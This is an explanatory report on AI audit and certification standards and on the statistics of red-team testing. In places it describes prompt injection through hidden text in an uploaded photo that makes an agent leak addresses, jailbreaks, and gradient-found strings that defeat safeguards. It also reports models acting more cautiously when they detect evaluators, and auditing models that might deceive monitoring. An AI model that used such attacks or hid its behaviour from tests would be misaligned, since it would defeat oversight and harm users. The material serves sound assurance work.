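AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank. CEPA notes that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will give accurate answers, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. A buyer also couldn't use it to choose between ChatGPT and Claude, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have one.

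An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a company has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that it does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A certified company can act honestly and still deploy a biased hiring tool, because it might have tested carefully for the wrong problem, or found the bias and decided to accept it.

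A certificate may cover only part of a company's AI operations. CEPA reports that this is the case for AWS, Google and Microsoft, so a customer has to check that the certificate covers the product it is buying.

The certificate is still evidence that someone outside the company has checked who is responsible for AI risks and what happens when something goes wrong. A company with a working process is probably more likely to notice a biased model and fix it, but the certificate is much weaker evidence about the model than a test result would be.

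### EN 18286 adds the duties in the EU's AI Act

EN 18286 is the first European standard written to support the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote it, reported its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Authorities will now presume that a company following EN 18286 meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show otherwise.

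Those requirements are in Article 17 of the Act, which obliges every developer of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The European Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are "not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

EN 18286 and ISO 9001 define "quality" differently, according to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation for the British certifier BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). In ISO 9001 it means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while in EN 18286 it means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that saves an employer time but rejects qualified older applicants might count as high quality to the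 employer, but not under EN 18286.

The two standards are also based on different definitions of risk, a problem that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces to the law. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If a company unfairly rejects applicants and nobody complains, the risk to its objectives might be small, but the applicants are still harmed. ISO/IEC 42001 partly closes this gap by requiring companies to assess effects on people, but it leaves them more freedom to decide what to do about those effects.

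The practical differences are easiest to see in what the hiring tool's maker would have to add if it already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate:

- **A compliance strategy.** The company must write down how it will meet the Act, including which assessment procedure it will use. Naderi and colleagues find no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001.
- **Requirements and tests for each system.** The company must turn the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy and human oversight into requirements for the hiring tool itself, and test the tool against them before selling it. ISO/IEC 42001 asks for a testing process, and its more specific controls are open to selection.
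- **Data procedures.** Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company can exclude a data control if it gives a good reason. Article 17 makes procedures for data management compulsory.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The company must follow how the tool performs once employers are using it. The nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 is about how well the management system performs.
- **Reports to the authorities.** The company needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 draft, gives the outer limits as two days for incidents in critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most others.

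Much of the existing work would carry over. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for management responsibility, planning, staff and documentation, and lowest for product controls. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in customers finding both standards useful, but the assessment fits what the standards contain.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, because the standard omits some of what Article 17 requires and makes other parts optional, and the Commission hasn't cited it in the Official Journal. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which may cause confusion. "EN" means only that European standards bodies have adopted the standard. The presumption of compliance comes from citation in the Official Journal.

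Meeting EN 18286 doesn't prove full compliance either. Article 17 is about the company's processes, while the Act has separate requirements for the system's data, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies writing standards for those requirements missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that EN 18286 was still the only one of the Act's standards the EU had published. A maker of face recognition software can't yet use harmonised standards to avoid a notified body, because that exemption depends on the system requirements, which EN 18286 doesn't cover.

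Companies should also be wary of certifiers' descriptions of the law. In its presentation, BSI says on a slide about its testing service that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. That is wrong for the hiring tool's maker, which can assess its own system under Article 43.

### The NIST framework has no pass mark

The AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions. "Govern" is about policies and responsibilities, "Map" about understanding where a system will be used and whom it could affect, "Measure" about testing, and "Manage" about acting on the results. Together, the functions contain 72 outcomes that a company should aim for.

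The framework is voluntary and has no official certificate. American companies rely on it partly because state laws vary and there is no general federal law, as White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, an account of a 2026 standards conference.

An auditor would struggle to use NIST's framework as it stands. One of its outcomes is that the company evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The hiring tool, with its impact ratio of 0.85, could satisfy that, but so could a tool with a ratio of 0.50 if its maker had measured and recorded it. NIST deliberately leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, which makes the framework usable by both a hospital and a games studio. But two competent auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether the company had done enough, and the framework has no criterion for deciding who is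 right.

Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, made a broader version of this complaint at the conference. He said that standards describe what good looks like, but "they don't tell you how to measure good."

A company can get around the problem by writing a profile, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to a particular use. The hiring tool's profile might require an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for every group, calculated from at least 1,000 applications per group in which applicants stated their own sex and ethnicity. An auditor could clearly determine whether the tool meets that requirement, but a company that writes its own profile can choose thresholds it already meets. Governments have also published crosswalks, tables that match headings in the NIST framework to those in other standards, but these don't supply missing thresholds.

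### Accountants bring a method and need criteria

ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for limited and reasonable assurance, governs the auditor's work and contains no requirements for AI. The auditor has to take the criteria from another source, such as a law, ISO/IEC 42001 or a NIST profile. Illinois's instruction to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" seems to mean a standard like ISAE 3000, since ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the company being audited.

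Under ISAE 3000, accountants can accept only criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If a hiring tool's profile left out bias, an accountant should reject it as incomplete. It's less clear whether the accountant should reject one that included bias but set the minimum impact ratio at 0.60.

Some accounting firms already evaluate AI systems, sometimes against the NIST framework, and present the results in the style of a SOC report, according to the Journal of Accountancy. System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports are a family of reports from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Companies that buy software are used to asking for a SOC 2 report, which covers the controls a supplier uses to protect its service and its customers' data.

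SOC 2 has its own criteria, in five categories. Every report covers security. The supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

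A Type 2 report is more detailed than an ISO certificate. It describes the system, lists the auditor's tests and notes where controls failed. For example, if departing employees must lose access within a day, the auditor might check 25 departures and report that the supplier missed the deadline for two. The supplier usually shares the full report only with customers and others who have a reason to read it.

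The AICPA wrote the SOC 2 criteria for ordinary online services. An auditor can use them to check who is allowed to change an AI system, but they include no test of whether someone can prompt the system to misuse its access. KPMG expects the coming revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for them. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The certificate lasts a year, and a third party tests the agent every quarter.

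Testing suits agents because they can behave differently on each run, and because they hold passwords and act on instructions from people the company has no reason to trust. Sensiba, an audit firm seeking full accreditation for AIUC-1, presents adversarial testing as the standard's main attraction. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and try to persuade the agent to reveal its instructions or issue an undue refund. Deciding how many attempts are enough and how to score them is a matter for red-team standards.

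Quarterly tests also limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a new model version introduces a weakness the day after a test, the next test could catch it about three months later. With yearly audits, it could go unnoticed for almost a year, even if the auditor tests for it.

In the autumn of 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence. Desai runs Schellman, which does this kind of work. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting firms, described Schellman as the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 when it announced its own certificate.

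The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's security controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. It also gives AIUC-1 some of the accountants' credibility, which it needs. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, cautions that a single small company drives the initiative. AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the auditors, whereas ISO leaves accreditation to separate bodies. An insurer has a reason to want tests that find faults, since it pays when an insured agent fails. But AIUC also benefits when more companies get certified, and outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger.

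### One customer-service agent under three standards

Suppose an online furniture shop has an AI agent that answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200. The agent has about 1,000 conversations a day. The shop hires three auditors to examine it under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 (Type 2, security only) and AIUC-1. It doesn't need EN 18286, because this kind of customer service isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 47% of that standard's clauses would work unchanged for such a system, another 37% would work with some reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% would lose their content.

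The agent has four faults that the shop doesn't know about:

1. The shop assessed the agent's risks when it could only answer questions, and nobody repeated the assessment after it gained the power to issue refunds.
2. Two contractors who left months ago can still edit the agent's instructions.
3. A customer can hide text in a photo of a damaged chair that makes the agent reveal someone else's address.
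4. In about one conversation in 1,000, the agent gives the wrong deadline for returning faulty goods, and the customer loses a refund.

| Fault | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated risk assessment | Probably finds it | May find it | May find it |
| Former contractors' access | May find it | Probably finds it | May find it |
| Hidden text in a photo | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Probably finds it |
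| Rare wrong deadline | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | More likely than not misses it |

The ISO auditor starts with the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and finds the first fault from the dates, because the assessment is older than the refund feature. The auditor also asks whether the shop tested the agent's security and sees a report showing that it did, but the testers only typed hostile messages and never uploaded a photo. An auditor with experience of AI attacks might notice the omission. The standard doesn't require the auditor to try an attack, though, so the hidden text probably goes unnoticed.

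The SOC 2 auditor compares a list of people who have left with a list of people who can change the agent, and finds the two contractors on both. The auditor also checks that the agent can open customer records only through its own account and that the shop logs every request. Both controls work even when the agent reveals the address, because the agent is allowed to read customer records and the log records it doing so. The fault is in how the agent decides what to do with its access, which the security criteria weren't designed to test.

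The AIUC-1 tester attacks the agent directly. Hiding instructions in uploaded files is a well-known attack, so a competent tester would probably try it and find the leak. The wrong deadline is harder to find because it occurs rarely and without an attack. If the error appears at random in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations about returns, a tester who holds 500 of them has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing it. Meanwhile, the shop misinforms roughly one customer a day, or 90 between quarterly tests.

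The AIUC-1 tester would need about 3,000 conversations about returns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The shop's own complaint records might reveal the problem sooner. The ISO auditor may well read some of them, but mainly to check that staff dealt with each complaint. The auditor could easily overlook three complaints about return deadlines among several hundred.

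## What can red-team testing standards settle?

In a red-team test, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Standards can settle how testers run, count and report these tests, so that readers can compare the results. They are less able to settle how much failure is acceptable, because that depends on the harm. Most current guides leave that decision to the company that builds or deploys the system. All the guides are voluntary, and several are drafts. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 42119-7, was still in preparation in late August 2026.

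### What a tester has to write down

Suppose the furniture shop from the earlier example wants to know whether a stranger can get its customer-service agent to reveal someone else's home address. The shop would learn very little from a report that the agent "passed red-teaming". Another tester could repeat the test only if the report covered six things.

| Item | Example for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
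| Harm | The agent reveals another customer's full address; a town alone doesn't count |
| Testers | Two security specialists with 40 hours and a program that writes prompts |
| Access | The public chat window only |
| Attempts | 300 separate conversations of up to ten messages each |
| Judging | An AI model reads every transcript, and a person checks each one it flags |
| System | The version in use on 3 March, with its usual filters switched on |

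The harm needs defining because "red-teaming" has no settled scope. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator for products built on large language models (LLMs), uses the term for tests of a product's written output, including tests that use harmless conversations as well as attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers only testing from an attacker's point of view, but includes the software around the model. The shop could hire one firm under each guide and receive reports on quite different things.

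An unskilled tester can miss faults and make a weak system look strong. IMDA recommends AI specialists for deliberate attacks and experts such as doctors or lawyers for harms in their own fields. Access also affects the results, since a tester who can read the agent's hidden instructions will probably find faults faster than one who can't.

The report should also state which safeguards were on during the test. Companies sometimes relax their defences for a test, and the Japanese guide includes a step for restoring them afterwards. Testing with the filters off is a sensible way to study the underlying model, but it doesn't show how the agent that customers use would behave.

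Even with all six items, a second tester may not be able to reproduce a particular leak, because the agent's replies vary from run to run. A test is therefore repeatable if someone else who follows the same method gets a similar failure rate.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

Red teams usually measure the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. This rate can look reassuringly low even for a system that an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly break.

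If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate per attempt, that is about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose one of 100 prompts always works on the agent and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed. The formula also doesn't account for real attackers learning from their failures.

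Even when a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. The highest rate reasonably consistent with n clean attempts is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the shop's tester makes 300 attempts and sees no leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%. At a 1% leak rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one leak.

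IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 10%, and one on 200 prompts rules out rates above 1.5%. These sample sizes are adequate for a first look at a low-risk product but far too small for a harm that the company wants to keep below one in 10,000.

A footnote in IMDA's guide wrongly states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The formula gives only about 63% confidence for that number of prompts, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. A company that relied on the footnote would greatly overestimate what its test could rule out.

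A large number of prompts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In one of IMDA's case studies, a testing firm used an LLM to turn 68 questions about sensitive topics into 680 prompts for a company's customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot handled all 680 safely, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4% on its failure rate. But ten variants of one question are not ten independent trials. If they all tended to pass or fail together, the test would count as only 68 trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

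The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. Three hundred failed attempts by a novice are weak evidence of an expert's chances, and another 3,000 by the same novice would add little.

### How two honest testers can publish different figures

If the agent leaks an address in 1% of attempts, several testers could examine the same version with the same prompts and still publish any of these figures without making an arithmetic error.

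| What the tester reports | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Share of single attempts that leak an address | 1% |
| Share of customers whose address leaks within 100 attempts | 63% |
| The same, with an AI judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies | 95% |
| The same, with a correct judge but a stricter definition that excludes half the leaks | 39% |

False alarms inflate the 95% figure. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge flags the 100 real leaks and also 198 of the 9,900 harmless replies. The apparent success rate is therefore about 3%, although two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. At that rate, the chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts is about 95%.

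Two testers who agree on everything can still get different results by chance. If a system leaks on 1% of attempts and each tester makes 100 attempts, each has a 37% chance of seeing no leaks and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. One could therefore report no leaks and the other a 2% leak rate.

Red-team results can depend on how many messages a test sends and which language it uses. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that widely used benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers because they test only one message at a time. Cisco sells AI security products, but arithmetic supports its point, since each further attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that products may protect data less consistently in some languages than in others.

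Another approach is to report the attacker's costs instead of the success rate. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost is easier for non-specialists to interpret than a percentage, and it takes persistence into account. But the estimate depends on the tester's skill and on current prices, so it will go out of date.

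A reporting standard could remove much of this confusion by requiring the raw counts, the success rate per attempt and the success rate over a fixed number of attempts. The shop could then see that 1% per attempt and 63% over repeated attempts describe the same agent.

### What the current guides fix and leave open

ISO/IEC 42119-7 will be a technical specification for red-teaming any kind of AI. According to the scope ISO/IEC registered in April 2025, it will define terms and explain how to plan and carry out a test. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed the project as an approved work item, an early stage, on its page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. The scope describes the document as guidance, so it may contain little that an auditor could enforce.

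A companion document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, may be more useful to auditors because ISO/IEC plans to include requirements as well as guidance. It covers quality and safety tests of generative AI that takes in and produces text. Singapore proposed it, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, and a working group has prepared a draft. Of these three parts, ISO/IEC (2025) has published only 42119-2, which applies general software-testing standards to AI.

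In the United States, the guidance comes from NIST and its AI testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, explains that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, so recent NIST titles use "SI". The new name doesn't limit the guidance to more advanced systems.

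NIST has mostly written about tests other than red-teaming. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks, which put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. Two more NIST drafts followed in November. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) offers a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and defences against them, and is open for comment until 18 December. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than with, say, an internet search. They matter for red-teaming because a model can answer a forbidden question without giving an attacker any real help.

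Governments have also written guidance together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 for third-party evaluators, explicitly excludes red-teaming.

The Singaporean and Japanese guides do cover it. Singapore's IMDA published version 1.0 of its guide in January 2026. The guide suggests measures for five common risks, but says every organisation must set its own pass mark, preferably before testing. One of its examples is Litmus, a test service for Singapore's government agencies, which has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe replies. At that failure rate, an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 14 attempts. The government investigates every failure on the most serious topics, so the 95% mark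 applies to lesser harms, such as an embarrassing remark.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is stronger on records. It recommends keeping all available logs, and its test report includes the preconditions, the actual prompts and replies, the reason for counting an attack as successful, and whether the company noticed the attack. But the team's time and budget determine which attacks it tries. In August 2026, the institute's website listed version 1.10, from March 2025, as the guide's latest version.

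MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, specifies the most about how a test is run. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a system gives unsafe replies to ordinary harmful requests. A draft extension repeats the test with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety rules. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the "resilience gap". If 98% of a system's replies are safe in the ordinary test and 80% are safe under attack, the gap is 18 percentage points. Both tests use the same judge and the same five grades, so a change of judge can't produce the gap. None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary test.

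MLCommons hoped to finish the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its AILuminate page still described version 0.5 as a draft. The benchmark uses known attacks, so a good grade shows that the developer has dealt with those but is weaker evidence of protection against new ones.

| Document | Latest known status | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In preparation, August 2026 | Planned: terms and process | Final content |
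| AILuminate Jailbreak | Draft 0.5, June 2026 | Judge, grades and attack set | New attacks; long conversations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Good practice for benchmarks | Red-teaming by people |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Version 1.0, January 2026 | Risks, measures, suggested minimum prompts | Pass mark |
| Japan's guide | Version 1.10, March 2025 | Roles, steps, records | Amount of testing |

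More detailed manuals are also appearing. In October, the software-security group OWASP released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which sets out eight phases from planning to repair and emphasises findings that others can reproduce.

### Why a well-documented test can still be wrong

A test can follow a guide exactly and still fail to measure the system's real behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses this by requiring evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity, meaning that test results carry over to real use, is the hardest to show.

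Automated judges are a common source of error. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated scans flag many attacks as successful when they weren't, and has experts check the results by hand. IMDA adds that AI judges can give different answers on different runs and tend to prefer longer replies. The usual remedy, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, is to compare the judge's decisions with those of people on a sample of replies.

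That sample has to be large if leaks are rare. Suppose the shop's AI judge flags three of 300 conversations, and a person reads 50 of those it passed and finds no missed leaks. By the rule of three, as many as 6% of the passed conversations could contain one, six times the rate the judge found. Checking only the flagged conversations would catch false alarms but no missed leaks.

Another problem is contamination, where test prompts end up in a model's training data. The model may then handle those prompts well but still fail on fresh ones. MLCommons doesn't give developers advance access to its prompts or its judge, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on unseen data, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. But outsiders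 can't repeat a test if the prompts are secret. A standard could let a trusted body keep the prompts secret and rerun the test on request.

Updates can make an accurate result obsolete. IMDA advises companies to repeat the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model or new instructions, and to run a smaller set at scheduled reviews. A small set catches only large changes. If an update raised the agent's leak rate from 0.1% to 2%, a 30-prompt review would have a 55% chance of detecting no leaks.

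If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, using more prompts won't solve the problem. Krywko describes an experiment on this kind of recognition in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that it had given leading models the same tasks while varying the identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user was on the staff of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers can't rely on that reasoning to detect recognition.

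A small average effect could still matter for rare harms. Suppose an agent leaked addresses in 5% of real attacks but in only 0.1% of those it took for tests. A tester making 300 attempts would have a 74% chance of seeing no leak, and in that case would report an upper bound of 1% on the leak rate. That bound would be correct for attacks the agent took for tests, but the rate in real attacks would be five times higher.

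Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Reading a random selection of real conversations would do that. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Real conversations could show whether a model behaves worse outside tests, but a developer can't sample them before release. Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve the underlying problem.

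Standards could require testers to describe how closely their test resembled ordinary use and whether they checked for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. These disclosures would help readers judge how far to trust a result that showed no problems, though they wouldn't make the result more accurate.

### Do voluntary standards let companies choose easy tests?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary standards, but being voluntary doesn't by itself make a standard quick to produce. The Japan AI Safety Institute revised its guide six months after first publishing it, and MLCommons added French to its benchmark within about two months of launch. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42119-7 had been in development for 16 months in August 2026 and was still at an early stage. ISO standards are voluntary too, but the faster documents come from bodies that don't need agreement among dozens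 of countries.

Voluntary standards also draw on people who build and test these systems. IMDA used the experience of more than 30 companies in a testing pilot, and received comments from over 60. The group behind AILuminate included researchers from Stanford and Columbia, civil society representatives, and engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Those engineers know how the systems fail, but their employers have an interest in tests their products can pass.

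The main objection is that companies will pick the standard, the number of prompts and the pass mark that suit them. For example, a system that fails on 2% of prompts has a 55% chance of a perfect score on a 30-prompt test. If the company runs three such tests with fresh prompts and publishes only the best result, its chance of reporting a perfect score rises to 91%. With a single test of 200 prompts, the chance falls to about 2%.

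Publication is voluntary as well. MLCommons removed the names of the systems from its draft jailbreak results (*Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*). Anonymity is reasonable while a method is under development, and it may persuade more companies to take part. But buyers can't use anonymous results to avoid weak systems, so developers have less reason to improve them.

The objection to voluntary standards is stronger for pass marks than for methods. Experts can revise advice on judges and prompts as the technology changes, and a company gains little by choosing one sound method over another. But a company can benefit from choosing the size of the test, the pass mark and which runs to disclose. Regulators could set rules on those three for the most serious harms and leave the rest to the voluntary guides. Illinois's law requires auditors to follow "best practices" without naming any, so the state's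 regulators could start by requiring companies to set the number of attempts before testing begins.

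## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An auditor needs enough access to check the claim it reports on, and enough independence to publish findings the developer dislikes. Someone who can only send questions to a model may find faults, but can't tell whether the developer followed its own safety rules. Most outside assessments of leading AI models still rely on public information and public products. The developer usually picks the assessor, pays for the work and influences its scope. A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, found that auditors picked and paid by the factories they audited misreported pollution on a large scale, and that they misreported much less when someone else picked and paid them. Neither Illinois nor California has changed who picks and pays AI auditors.

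### What each kind of access can support

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into categories that later writers still use. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

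The table applies these categories to the hiring tool, with a separate row for staff and documents.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The tool picked 40% of the men and 34% of the women in this test | The tool never uses an applicant's sex |
| The model's internals | A little further training doesn't bring back a bias the developer removed | The developer knew about the bias before release |
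| Training data and logs | The developer trained the tool on past decisions that favoured men | Managers would have stopped the release if the tests had gone badly |
| Staff and documents | A manager delayed the last release until the bias test was finished | The tool treats men and women alike today |

Queries are a good way to prove that a fault exists. If the tool accepts a man's application and repeatedly rejects an identical one from a woman, an auditor can tell that something is wrong without seeing the weights. But failing to find a fault this way is much weaker evidence that none exists, and queries don't let an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. If the furniture shop's agent refuses every attack, a tester who can only send queries can't tell whether the model is robust or a filter in front of it is blocking the attacks. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer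 who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Queries work on any model design, carry less risk of leaks than deeper access, and test the system itself instead of documents about it. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because Transluce found that some models answer more cautiously when a question appears to come from an AI lab's employee. The guarantee also fails if the version the developer supplies for testing differs from the one customers use.

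White-box access makes the search for faults much faster. A program can calculate the gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use it to look for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images because words can't change by tiny amounts, but such searches still find strings of gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. An auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

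White-box tests give a better picture of the worst case than tests through a chat window, although methods for interpreting a model's internals are still too imperfect to prove that it is safe. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models and then worked on the closed ones. Attackers may also steal a model outright, and at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer might object that customers and attackers only ever get the chat window. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, when it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code.

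To check claims about the company, auditors need to see documents and talk to people. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to staff. Diakopoulos points out that firms often build their products on another developer's model, so an auditor of the hiring tool might also need access from the model's supplier.

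An auditor also can't query a model it doesn't know exists. A developer's public chatbot may be its best-behaved system, while an internal research model has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for such models by comparing a company's computing power with the training runs it has declared. If its chips did 100 units of work in a quarter and its records account for only 80, the auditor should ask about the other 20. They concede that this accounting is technically difficult, and that less demanding audits will have to rely on what a company reports about its computing use.

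*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared terms and access tiers. These would help regulators abroad, who otherwise have to work out from each report what the auditor could see.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a research institute that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the auditor itself. AVERI's proposal for four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), published in January 2026 with co-authors from many other organisations, ties an auditor's confidence in a conclusion to the evidence behind it. The proposal's cost estimates are its own and very rough.

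| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of queries to several model versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the model's internals; test logs; unredacted safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
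| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some other industries wouldn't call the result an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. For example, it repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

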